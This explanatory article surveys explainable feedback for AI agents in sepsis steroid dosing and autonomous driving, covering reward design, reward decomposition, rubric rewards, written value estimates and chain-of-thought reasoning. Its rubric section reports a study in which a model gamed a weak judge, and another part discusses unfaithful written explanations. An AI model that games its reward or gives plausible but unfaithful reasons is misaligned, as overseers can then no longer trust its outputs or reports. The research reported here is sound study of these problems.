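# Explainable feedback for AI agents in healthcare and transport

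## How feedback shapes an agent's decisions and why it is hard to see

An AI agent is a software system that observes a situation, chooses actions and carries them out over several steps. Some agents control machines; others search the web or write and run code. Feedback steers all of them. It includes any signal about past or proposed behaviour that changes what the agent does next or how its developers train it, such as a score, a failed test, a criticism from another model or a correction from a person. Research on explainable feedback aims to show the people who answer for an agent's decisions, such as a doctor or a crash investigator, how those signals led to a particular decision. The need is most obvious in healthcare and transport, where a wrong decision can injure someone.

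### A dosing agent and a driving agent

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and doctors still disagree about which patients should get steroids for it. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to recommend a daily steroid dose in intensive care, using the records of 3,070 patients. For each day of a patient's stay, up to seven days, the agent receives 17 facts and measurements, such as age, heart rate, blood glucose and an organ failure score. It then picks one of ten options, from no steroid up to 400 mg in steps of 50 mg, or more than 400 mg. The agent is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The study used only past records,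 so the agent's recommendations did not affect any patient's treatment. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes an earlier system, the AI Clinician, that recommends actions for patients with sepsis in the same way.

The rule by which an agent picks its action in each situation is its policy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. To improve a policy, training needs a measure of what counts as better, and in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that measure is a number, the reward. The dosing agent's reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return of one whole course of events is the sum of the rewards along it:

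$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $s_{t+1}$ the state that follows. (Many systems, the dosing agent among them, also discount later rewards slightly.)

A driving agent works on the same principle, but its reward has more parts. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car earns points at every time step for distance covered along the lane and for speed, and loses points for drifting from the lane's centre. At the end, it gets a bonus for completing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road.

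A driving agent can practise in simulation, but Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, argues that replaying recorded traffic is not enough because the recorded cars don't react to the agent. In Waymo's closed-loop simulator, the surrounding traffic responds to what the agent does, such as braking. The dosing agent had no simulated patients to practise on, and learned instead from records of what doctors had done. Its training method deliberately penalises doses that rarely appear in those records, because the agent would otherwise overrate them.

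For some tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. Developers then collect human judgements, often by showing people two outputs and asking which is better, and use them to train a reward model that predicts how people would score a new output. The agent trains on these predictions instead of direct human judgements.

### Where the feedback comes from

*A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, IJCAI conference, 2025) covers agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. It sorts feedback by whether it comes from the agent itself, outside tools or models, other agents, or people.

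Reflexion is the standard example of an agent that produces its own feedback. In the method that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe, a language model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt, often with nothing more than pass or fail. The model then receives the attempt and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The note goes into a memory, the memory goes into the prompt for the next attempt, and the loop repeats, usually with room for one to three notes. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of trying. (The survey by Liu, Bai and colleagues lists 54% for Reflexion on ALFWorld after three rounds, so a lot depends on the set-up.)

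StepCoder, a system for writing programs, learns from the messages of an outside tool, the compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run. The survey's example of feedback from other agents is debate, in which several agents argue over a question in rounds while a judge manages the exchange. Its examples of human feedback include a simulated 3D world in which people corrected agents that had strayed from their goals.

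Some kinds of human feedback carry more information than others. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, point out that a rating is easy to collect but gives little guidance on what to improve, whereas an edit is a clear signal but takes the person more effort. Systems can also infer feedback from what people do, which is unobtrusive but ambiguous. A doctor who ignores a recommended dose may think it is wrong, or may know that the patient is about to leave the unit.

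The four sources of feedback overlap more than the survey's scheme suggests. In Reflexion, for example, the agent writes its own notes, but it bases them on a score that may come from outside.

### Where the feedback ends up

Anyone trying to reconstruct a decision needs to know where the feedback went more than where it came from. In a survey of agents that reason and act, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) separate feedback that developers train into a model from feedback that an agent uses while it works.

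Feedback during training changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its neural network. These changes last and affect how the model handles new cases. Zhang and colleagues trained their dosing agent on one database, fixed its policy, and applied it to 372 patients from another. Feedback during training had already shaped the weights that produced the agent's recommendations for those patients.

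Feedback at run time goes into the agent's memory or prompt and does not change its weights. Reflexion, for example, stores notes in the agent's memory, where an investigator can read them. Some run-time feedback leaves less of a record. An agent may produce complete answers until one passes a test, without using any information from the failed attempts. Liu, Wei and colleagues call such pass-or-fail signals "non-diagnostic" because they fix the output without explaining the failure.

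One event can affect an agent's behavior both immediately and through later training. If a safety driver grabs the wheel, the car changes course at once, and the recording may later become training data for the whole fleet.

### Why the path is hard to follow

Much of the difficulty begins with the reward, because it squeezes several aims into one number. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of their reward that adds small daily terms to the final ±1:

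$$r_t = r_{\text{terminal}} + 0.1\,\text{clip}\!\left(\tfrac{\text{SOFA}_t - \text{SOFA}_{t+1}}{4}, -1, 1\right) + 0.05\,\text{clip}\!\left(\tfrac{E_t - E_{t+1}}{100}, -1, 1\right)$$

SOFA is the organ-failure score, where lower is better; $E$ is the amount by which blood glucose exceeds 180 mg/dL; and "clip" keeps each fraction between −1 and 1. The agent receives a reward of 0.10 when a patient's organ-failure score drops by four points in a day with no change in glucose. It also receives 0.10 when the score drops by two points and excess glucose falls by 100 mg/dL. Nobody can tell from the reward alone which of these two clinical events occurred.

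The weights in such a formula are value judgements, and most people affected by them never see them. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the car a different reward when the passenger asks for comfort. Speed counts for less, and the car-following part of the formula becomes twice a score for time to collision, plus 1.5 times a score for the gap to the car ahead, minus the square of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The passenger feels a smoother ride, but the safety margin the formula would give up for it depends on the weights of 2 and 1.5 and on the squaring of the jerk.

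Even specialists misjudge these totals, although they have the whole formula in front of them when they write it. Knox and colleagues took nine published driving rewards and compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking place. Under seven of the nine, the crash trip had the higher total. With invented figures, a car that earns one point a metre and loses 100 for a crash finishes on 400 if it crashes after 500 metres, while a parked car finishes on zero. All nine rewards also tolerated more crashes per kilometre than a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and all are research rewards from 2021 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about the cars on the road today.

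Results also arrive long after the action. If a patient receives steroids on Monday and dies on Saturday, the dosing agent gets a single −1 for a week of choices, and training has to estimate how much each dose contributed, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The agent's discount factor of 0.99 does little to separate early doses from late ones, because a reward six days away keeps about 94% of its value. *Smart Imitator* describes the same problem in other treatment agents that use death as the only reward, with a late signal in sepsis and a very sparse one in diabetes, where treatment goes on for years.

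The usual remedy is to add interim rewards for behaviour that tends to go with good results, but this also makes the agent's decisions harder to understand. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on driving agents and found that 13 clearly added such rewards. Several of them reward behaviour that is sensible most of the time, such as staying near the lane's centre or not changing lanes, but can be wrong on a particular road. One team reported that its car took poor lines through bends partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track. An observer who sees a car stay in the centre when it should move over may be seeing the effect of a reward added to speed up training.

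When a learned model supplies the score, that model needs explaining too. A reward model condenses many people's preferences into a network that returns a number without reasons. Language models that grade other models can give reasons, but Liu, Bai and colleagues note that these models' verdicts change with the order of the answers and favour long ones. Companies use learned models to evaluate agents during development. For example, Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a component called the Critic that evaluates the driving.

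The dosing study gives a small example of how opaque a learned score can be. Zhang and colleagues could not try the policy on patients, so they fitted another model to the records to estimate each policy's return. It estimated 1.94 for the agent and 1.84 for the doctors. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reward as the paper defines it. With 38.6% of the patients dying, the +1s and −1s average about 0.23 under the doctors' care. The daily extras could add at most 0.15 a day for seven days, so the doctors' return could be at most about 1.28. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a difference of scale, but a clinician who saw only the two estimates could not find it.

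The effect of feedback is also hard to trace in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The dosing network is tiny by current standards, with 17 inputs, two layers of 256 units and ten outputs. That comes to about 73,000 weights, while language models have billions or more. Each training step uses 256 patient-days at once and slightly changes a great many weights, so no single weight holds what the network learned from a single patient. Zhang and colleagues used SHAP, a technique for estimating which inputs matter, and found that the patient's sex, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate were among the main influences on the recommended dose. This is useful, but it doesn't show which outcomes during training led the network to treat those inputs as it does.

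Design choices can make this better or worse. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to recognise when a light turns green, and now warns about rivals' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" systems. An investigator can check whether a separate pedestrian detector missed a pedestrian, but has fewer places to look in a single network that turns camera input into steering.

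When agents exchange feedback with one another, it can be unclear which message changed the decision, even if every message is available to read. Liu, Wei and colleagues describe medical designs in which a triage agent passes a case to several specialist agents, who discuss it over a number of rounds before a lead-physician agent combines their opinions. Liu, Bai and colleagues warn that free discussion among three or more agents can get out of control, and that a group may agree on a wrong answer.

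The last obstacle is commercial secrecy. A company that trains an agent holds the reward, the training data and the logs, and may treat them as trade secrets, so a hospital or an accident investigator has only what the company chooses to publish. Details can also be missing for reasons other than secrecy. Of ten academic papers on driving agents that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward and the related settings, and they got the remaining details by writing to the researchers. All eight teams that explained how they designed their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

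### From opacity to explanation

Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that it is often unclear how feedback mechanisms make and adjust decisions, and that this undermines users' trust, especially in healthcare and transport. They cite no study of doctors, patients or passengers to support this claim. As remedies, they suggest visualisation tools, metrics of transparency, explanations in natural language (they point to natural language reinforcement learning, which puts feedback into words) and feedback on each step of a task, as in the AMOR system. The comparison in their survey covers questions based on Wikipedia, simulated household tasks and simulated shopping, and mainly measures how often agents succeed. It does not test whether any of the four remedies helps people understand an agent better or gives them better reason to trust it.

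According to the survey, Reflexion is easier to interpret than ordinary reinforcement learning because people can read the stored notes. But the notes may misstate why the model failed, and the model may not act on them. Researchers therefore distinguish faithful explanations, which correctly state the factors that caused a decision, from plausible ones, which readers find convincing whether or not they are faithful.

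Suppose the dosing agent recommends no steroid and attaches a note giving high blood glucose as the reason. Most doctors would accept this, since steroids raise glucose. But if the deciding factor was actually the patient's sex, the note would be plausible but unfaithful. It would be more dangerous than no note, because the doctor would stop looking for the real reason. An explanation can also be faithful in a sense but unconvincing, such as a complete list of 73,000 weights.

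Researchers and regulators have pursued four broad approaches to these problems. Some want to make the feedback itself readable, with written comments or judgements on single steps instead of a bare score. Others want the agent to explain its decisions in words. A third group uses the trace, the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and actions, to establish what the agent did before asking why. Others would rather test the results, because they think a drug-dosing or driving agent should be judged by how patients and road users fare.

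## The case for feedback that people can read

One remedy for unreadable feedback is to write it in a form people can understand. Designers can split a driving reward into named parts, doctors can list what a good medical answer must contain, and reviewers can correct an agent one step at a time. People can then inspect the feedback before training turns it into small changes across thousands or billions of weights. This gives designers a chance to catch a badly chosen reward before anyone gets hurt, and leaves investigators less to reconstruct after an accident.

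### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when lives or liberty are at stake, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. A common way to explain a black box is to fit a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original on 90% of patients, a doctor treating one patient can't tell whether that patient is among the other 10%.

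Even a near-perfect match in predictions would not make the explanation faithful, since the two models may use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a score that uses only those two could produce the same pattern.

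Rudin's alternative is a model that is readable from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points table like those doctors already use. She calls the common belief among researchers that such models are less accurate a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful variables. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

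Rudin's claim is most plausible for cases like the steroid-dosing agent, which has 17 named inputs. It is harder to defend for a car that steers from camera images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in vision, and claims only that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. Most of her evidence also comes from single predictions, whereas an agent makes a chain of choices that affect one another. Readable policies for agents do exist, though. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works on policies that are understandable by design, such as rules, decision trees or equations, although some of these works were aimed at better performance rather than explanation. Another 34 works fit a readable imitation to an opaque policy, which is the practice Rudin objects to.

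Rudin suggests a law against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so that a hospital could compare the accuracy of a one-page points table with that of the 73,000-weight dosing network before buying anything. She concedes that readable models take more expert time and harder computation, and that companies earn less from a model anyone can copy.

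Her argument is about the finished model. Readable feedback is a more modest goal, because people may understand a reward without understanding the policy it trains. But designers can use it for tasks that no short list of rules could handle.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

Many agents choose between actions by comparing Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Like a single reward, a single Q-value mixes everything the designer cares about. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, kept the ingredients apart. The designer divides the reward into named types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type $c$. The separate values add up to the total:

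$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent ranks action $a_1$ above action $a_2$, the method subtracts one from the other, type by type:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

In an invented example, a car comes up behind a slow van and can either brake or change lane. Braking scores 6 points more than changing lane for safety and 2 more for keeping to the rules, but 3 fewer for progress and 1 fewer for comfort. The total is $6+2-3-1=+4$, so the car brakes.

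Four numbers are easy to take in, but some rewards have ten or more parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together:

$$\text{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d,\qquad d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

In the example, the disadvantages $d$ sum to $3+1=4$, which happens to equal braking's overall lead. Safety's 6 points exceed 4, so safety alone is a sufficient explanation, and rule-keeping can be left out. If braking had gained only 3 points for safety, neither advantage would exceed 4 on its own, but together they would total 5, so the explanation would have to name both.

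The method also picks out the disadvantages that make each listed advantage necessary. In the changed example, without rule-keeping, only safety's 3-point advantage would remain. The 3-point disadvantage in progress only equals that advantage, so progress and comfort are both needed to show why safety alone was not enough.

The explanation is only as good as the separate values, and these are easy to get wrong. An earlier method, HRA, trains each value as if its own reward type would choose all the later actions. The values then describe futures that can't all happen. Juozapaitis and colleagues first find the next action with the highest total, and then train every value on the assumption that the agent will take that action:

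$$Q_c(s,a)\;\text{moves towards}\;r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. They prove that the separate values become correct if the agent keeps a table with an entry for every state and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the networks came close to the true values in a small grid world.

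In the same grid world, an HRA agent reached the square below a treasure and then kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The separate values showed that delaying always looked better to the agent than finishing, because taking the treasure ended the game and the value for gold was calculated as if the agent could still collect gold bars later.

The most useful result came from Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing. The trained agent landed safely and consistently, but near the landing pad the explanations consisted mostly of interim rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected the agent's choice. Many driving agents get interim rewards too, and splitting the reward would let a designer see when these dominate the agent's choices. Splitting the reward also exposed a training fault. Some reward types that could only be penalties had large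 positive values, which the researchers traced to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

These were small tasks, and the researchers used the explanations themselves. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic agents, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value, again to help designers find faults. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, concludes that explanations of this kind may help lay people understand an agent's objectives, but need further steps before anyone can act on them.

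Whether the dosing agent's reward can be split depends on which version Zhang and colleagues use. In the version with daily terms, two different patient-days can both earn 0.10. Splitting the reward would show that one day earned 0.10 for organ function and the other earned 0.05 each for organ function and glucose. The simpler version rewards only survival, so there is nothing to split. EDGE, a method described in the 2022 survey, may be more useful there because it learns which time steps contributed to the final reward.

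A more basic objection is that the split shows what the agent predicts but not how the network computed the prediction. The 6 points for safety mean that the agent predicts braking will be safer. They don't show whether the network was responding to a cyclist beside the van or to a shadow on the road. The prediction may also be wrong.

Despite this limit, the separate values have an advantage over the imitations that Rudin criticises, because they add up to the number that determines the action. Nobody has to guess at the trade-off afterwards. An investigator who knows that the car braked for safety can immediately look into what the system treated as dangerous.

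### Rewards written as checklists

Splitting a reward works when the designer can write it as a sum, which is difficult for something like a good answer to a medical question. Reward models can score such answers, but they tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the scorer named objectives instead. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric, a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A second model, the judge, then decides which criteria a new answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

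$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The weights $w_j$ are 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. An answer meets a Pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the Important one scores $2.2/2.9$, or about 0.76, and readers can see which criterion it missed.

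Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. A model trained on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10 scored 23.9% on held-out conversations. When the judge could also see a reference answer, the score rose to 31.7%, and with rubrics based on reference answers it reached 35.9%. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%.

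These rubric figures come from a version in which the judge reads the checklist and then gives one overall mark. This generally worked better than adding up the checklist items with fixed weights, though fixed weights are easier to inspect. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and leave the choice to developers. The result is a small counterexample to Rudin's claim, in a field that lacks the well-defined variables she had in mind.

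Designers can also choose the wrong criteria, or pick a judge that applies them badly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. They trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and had three stronger models check its decisions. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria the judge had just begun to credit, weighted by importance, that all three stronger models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

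HealthBench showed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

A better judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric, but the original model's when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Many criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, and too few penalised it for adding errors. Each criterion might look sensible to a doctor even though the list as a whole rewards the wrong kind of answer.

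Rubrics did make these faults relatively easy to find, because the criteria were in writing. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, for instance when an answer gave one of two required facts. In another 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. With a single overall mark, the researchers would have known only that the judges disagreed. Comparing judges criterion by criterion can therefore show what a learned scorer rewards. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the stronger judges can be wrong too, and a language model wrote the descriptions of the mistakes.

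The team also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. Across four training runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger judges' scores, and it levelled off or reversed while the weak judge's reward was still rising.

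Developers can also try to repair the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing faulty criteria before training starts. It contrasts this with *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same checklist twice.

### Values written in words

A rubric still ends in a number. In Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, the evaluation itself is a piece of text. The full method runs in a loop:

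1. A language model acts in a game or task and writes out its reasoning before each move.
2. The system collects possible continuations from a given position and records them as text.
3. A language model reads these continuations and writes an evaluation of the position or move, including threats and possible strategies.
4. A language model compares the written evaluations of several moves and reasons its way to a better choice.
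5. The developers fine-tune one model to write such evaluations and another to make the improved choices, and the loop starts again.

The third step replaces a standard equation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the average, over possible next steps, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Nobody can add or average sentences, so language models do both jobs:

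$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma V(s')\right]\quad\text{becomes}\quad V^L(s)\approx G_1\left(\left\{G_2\left(d,\,V^L(s')\right)\right\}\right)$$

$V^L$ is the written evaluation, and $d$ describes the move and its immediate result. $G_2$ replaces addition and combines this description with the evaluation of the next position. $G_1$ replaces the average and summarises several such continuations.

The paper gives an example from noughts and crosses. X holds two squares on a diagonal, O plays elsewhere, and X completes the line. An ordinary value function would give O's move a low number. The written evaluation adds that X was one move from winning and that O could have blocked the last square.

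Feng and colleagues also report that the win rate in noughts and crosses rose from about 0.4 to 0.9 against an opponent that moved at random. For Breakthrough, a board game played with pawns, they trained a small model to judge which side was ahead. It was right on more than 85% of new positions, compared with 61% for the best untrained language model and 50% for guessing.

A critic that writes in sentences is still a neural network, and its text can be fluent but wrong. The maze experiments show how much its usefulness depends on evidence. In the larger of two mazes, an agent that acted directly averaged −27.05, where higher is better. When a model first wrote an evaluation of each move without looking ahead, the average was −33.57, although the results varied widely. When the model based its evaluations on eight trial continuations of three steps each, the average improved to −12.23.

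People can check some of what such a critic writes, which they can't do with a bare number. In the board game Breakthrough, Feng and colleagues played out simulated games from each position and compared the results with the model's verdict. That tests the verdict but not the reasons given for it. It is also uncertain whether the next model acts on those reasons, even though it is instructed to use only the written evaluations. The same doubt applies to any chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers.

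The method is far from ready for use in hospitals or on roads. Feng and colleagues tested it mainly on tasks with a few separate actions and situations that can be described in text, and they note that it is much slower than ordinary reinforcement learning with small networks. Low-level robot control, with continuous movements and complex inputs, remains largely unexplored. The dosing agent's 17 inputs and ten options could easily be described in text. But the method needs to learn its evaluations from continuations of a situation, and the agent has only past records, which can't show how a patient would have fared on a different dose.

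### Correcting one step at a time

*AMOR* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes an agent's work readable by dividing it into fixed steps. The agent answers questions by searching a collection of documents. A module called Decompose breaks the question into smaller ones, and a search tool fetches a document for each. The Judge module checks whether the document is relevant. The Answer module extracts a reply and the passage that supports it, or reports that there is none, and the Complete module writes the final answer. Each module's output determines which module runs next.

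A reviewer can mark the output of any language-model module as right or wrong, or rewrite it. Training gives a reward of 1 to an output marked right and 0 to one marked wrong. If the reviewer rewrites an output, the new text becomes the target, with a reward of 1. The correction changes that module's own layers and the layers all modules share, but not the other modules' own layers.

Guan and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer only. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, and PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical abstracts. The figures below are percentages for a model with 7 billion weights.

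| Training | Correct, HotpotQA | Correct, PubMedQA | Evidence found, HotpotQA | Evidence found, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 33.6 | 73.4 | 41.1 | 69.2 |
| Plus feedback on final answers | 40.8 | 77.5 | 40.2 | 70.0 |
| Plus feedback on each step | 45.8 | 81.1 | 53.5 | 79.8 |

Feedback on final answers produced more correct answers, but the agent was hardly any better at finding the passages that supported them. Someone checking only the answers would have missed this. Feedback on each step improved both the answers and the search for supporting passages. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, however, feedback on final answers lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 11.1% to 9.4%, while feedback on each step raised it to 19.1%.

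This is the best evidence here that readable feedback can improve an agent as well as people's view of it. However, the feedback in these comparisons was simulated by a program that checked each step against known answers and supporting passages. In a separate test, one language-processing expert reviewed the agent's work on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, and the share of correct answers rose to 50.8%, compared with 45.8% with the automatic marks. Repeating this for a hospital's own guidelines would take a specialist a lot of time.

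Because the system is split into modules, developers can also see where to spend that time. In a check of 50 questions, Judge was right 97.2% of the time after step-by-step feedback, while Complete was right only 50% of the time. Steering a car is harder to divide into steps that a person can mark. Each module is also still a language model, so if Judge rejects the one abstract that mattered, a reviewer can see and correct the mistake but can't see what in the abstract led to it.

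## The case for having the agent explain itself in words

Someone reviewing AMOR's work can see that its Judge module rejected an abstract, but not why. The obvious remedy is for the agent to write down its reasons, as hospitals already ask doctors to do. A doctor who starts a patient on steroids records the reasons in the notes, so a colleague who disagrees can look up the blood pressure or the guideline and object before a nurse gives the first dose. If the doctor only recommended 200 mg, the colleague would have no reasons to check.

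Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) make this case for medical language models in *Fleming-R1*. A confident wrong answer can harm a patient, so in their view, reasoning that a doctor can check matters as much as accuracy. They cite a study in *Nature Medicine* in which language models diagnosed common abdominal conditions correctly 73% of the time, compared with 89% for clinicians. Newer models may do better, but as long as they make mistakes, doctors need a way to tell which answers are wrong.

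Developers of driving systems have similar hopes. NVIDIA, the chip company, claims that step-by-step reasoning improves both the driving and the explainability of its models. Claims like this bundle together things that need different evidence:

- **Written reasoning improves the agent's answers.** Developers can test this by comparing results with and without it.
- **It communicates.** A reader learns in familiar terms what the agent intends to do and on what grounds.
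- **It reveals what caused the decision.** This is what an accident investigator wants to know, and neither good results nor clear prose can establish it.

The dosing agent's invented note about blood glucose is clear but unfaithful. To find out whether stated reasons are the real ones, researchers have to change the reasons or the inputs and see whether the decision changes.

### How a model comes to write its reasons

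A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the prompt asks the model to work through a problem before answering, the model can draw on its intermediate steps when it writes the answer.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this helps. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, networks in which information about each token passes up through a fixed number of layers and can't pass back down. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write it out and read it back in. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which works as a kind of scratchpad.

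If an agent writes out its reasoning only because a prompt told it to, there is little reason to trust that reasoning. Developers train chatbots to produce text that looks helpful and harmless, and this training influences the written reasoning just as it does the rest of the output.

Reasoning models learn to write long chains through reinforcement learning. Liu, Li and colleagues use a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question $k$ times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

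$$A_i = r_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the text of the two right attempts more likely, including any false steps, and the text of the six wrong attempts less likely, including any sound reasoning.

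### A medical model whose steps earn no reward

Fleming-R1 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model was trained on worked examples written by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. This teacher model received each question with its correct answer and wrote a short chain of reasoning to connect them, with further rounds of revision for the hardest questions. Because it was given the answers, its chains justify a known conclusion rather than record how anyone reached it. The 32-billion-weight model skipped this stage because its base model could already reason at length.

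Reinforcement learning then had two stages, the second of which focused on questions the model kept getting wrong. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. Liu, Li and colleagues left out everything else, including length, to reduce the risk of reward hacking. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy in percent. MedQA uses questions from medical board exams, while JMED comes from real conversations between doctors and patients at an online hospital.

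| Training so far | Average of nine tests | MedQA | JMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4 | 59.9 | 59.2 |
| Plus the teacher's chains | 58.5 | 67.2 | 54.4 |
| Plus first stage of reinforcement learning | 61.2 | 69.4 | 59.6 |
| Plus second stage | 63.4 | 75.1 | 59.6 |

The rising average supports the claim that learning to reason in writing improves answers, but less strongly than it seems to. Each stage also trained the model on medical questions, and the paper reports no version trained on the same questions without written reasoning. The score on JMED barely changed during training, and for the 32-billion-parameter model it fell from 69.3% to 68.7%.

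All these tests are multiple choice and count only the chosen option, so the results don't show how often the model reached a right answer through wrong steps. A chain of reasoning that misstates a drug interaction but ends on the correct option earns the full reward. Liu, Li and colleagues criticise earlier training methods for rewarding mainly the final answer, because this gives little information about where the reasoning failed, for instance in a dosing error, but their own reward has the same weakness.

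Scoring the steps would address this but brings its own risks. Baichuan-M2, another medical model, was trained with a simulated patient and a reward for following clinical guidelines. Liu, Li and colleagues suspect that such rewards may favour fluent, sympathetic dialogue over sound logic. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a model in the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues learned to satisfy a weak judge. If nobody scores the steps, training does not directly reward them for being correct, but it does not directly reward them for looking good either.

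### From captions to plans in driving

Written explanations in driving began as something much like captions. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) used BDD-X, a set of driving videos paired with human-written explanations. One neural network, the controller, predicted from the video how the car should accelerate and change course. Another produced a sentence explaining the action. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example "slow down because of the stop light ahead".

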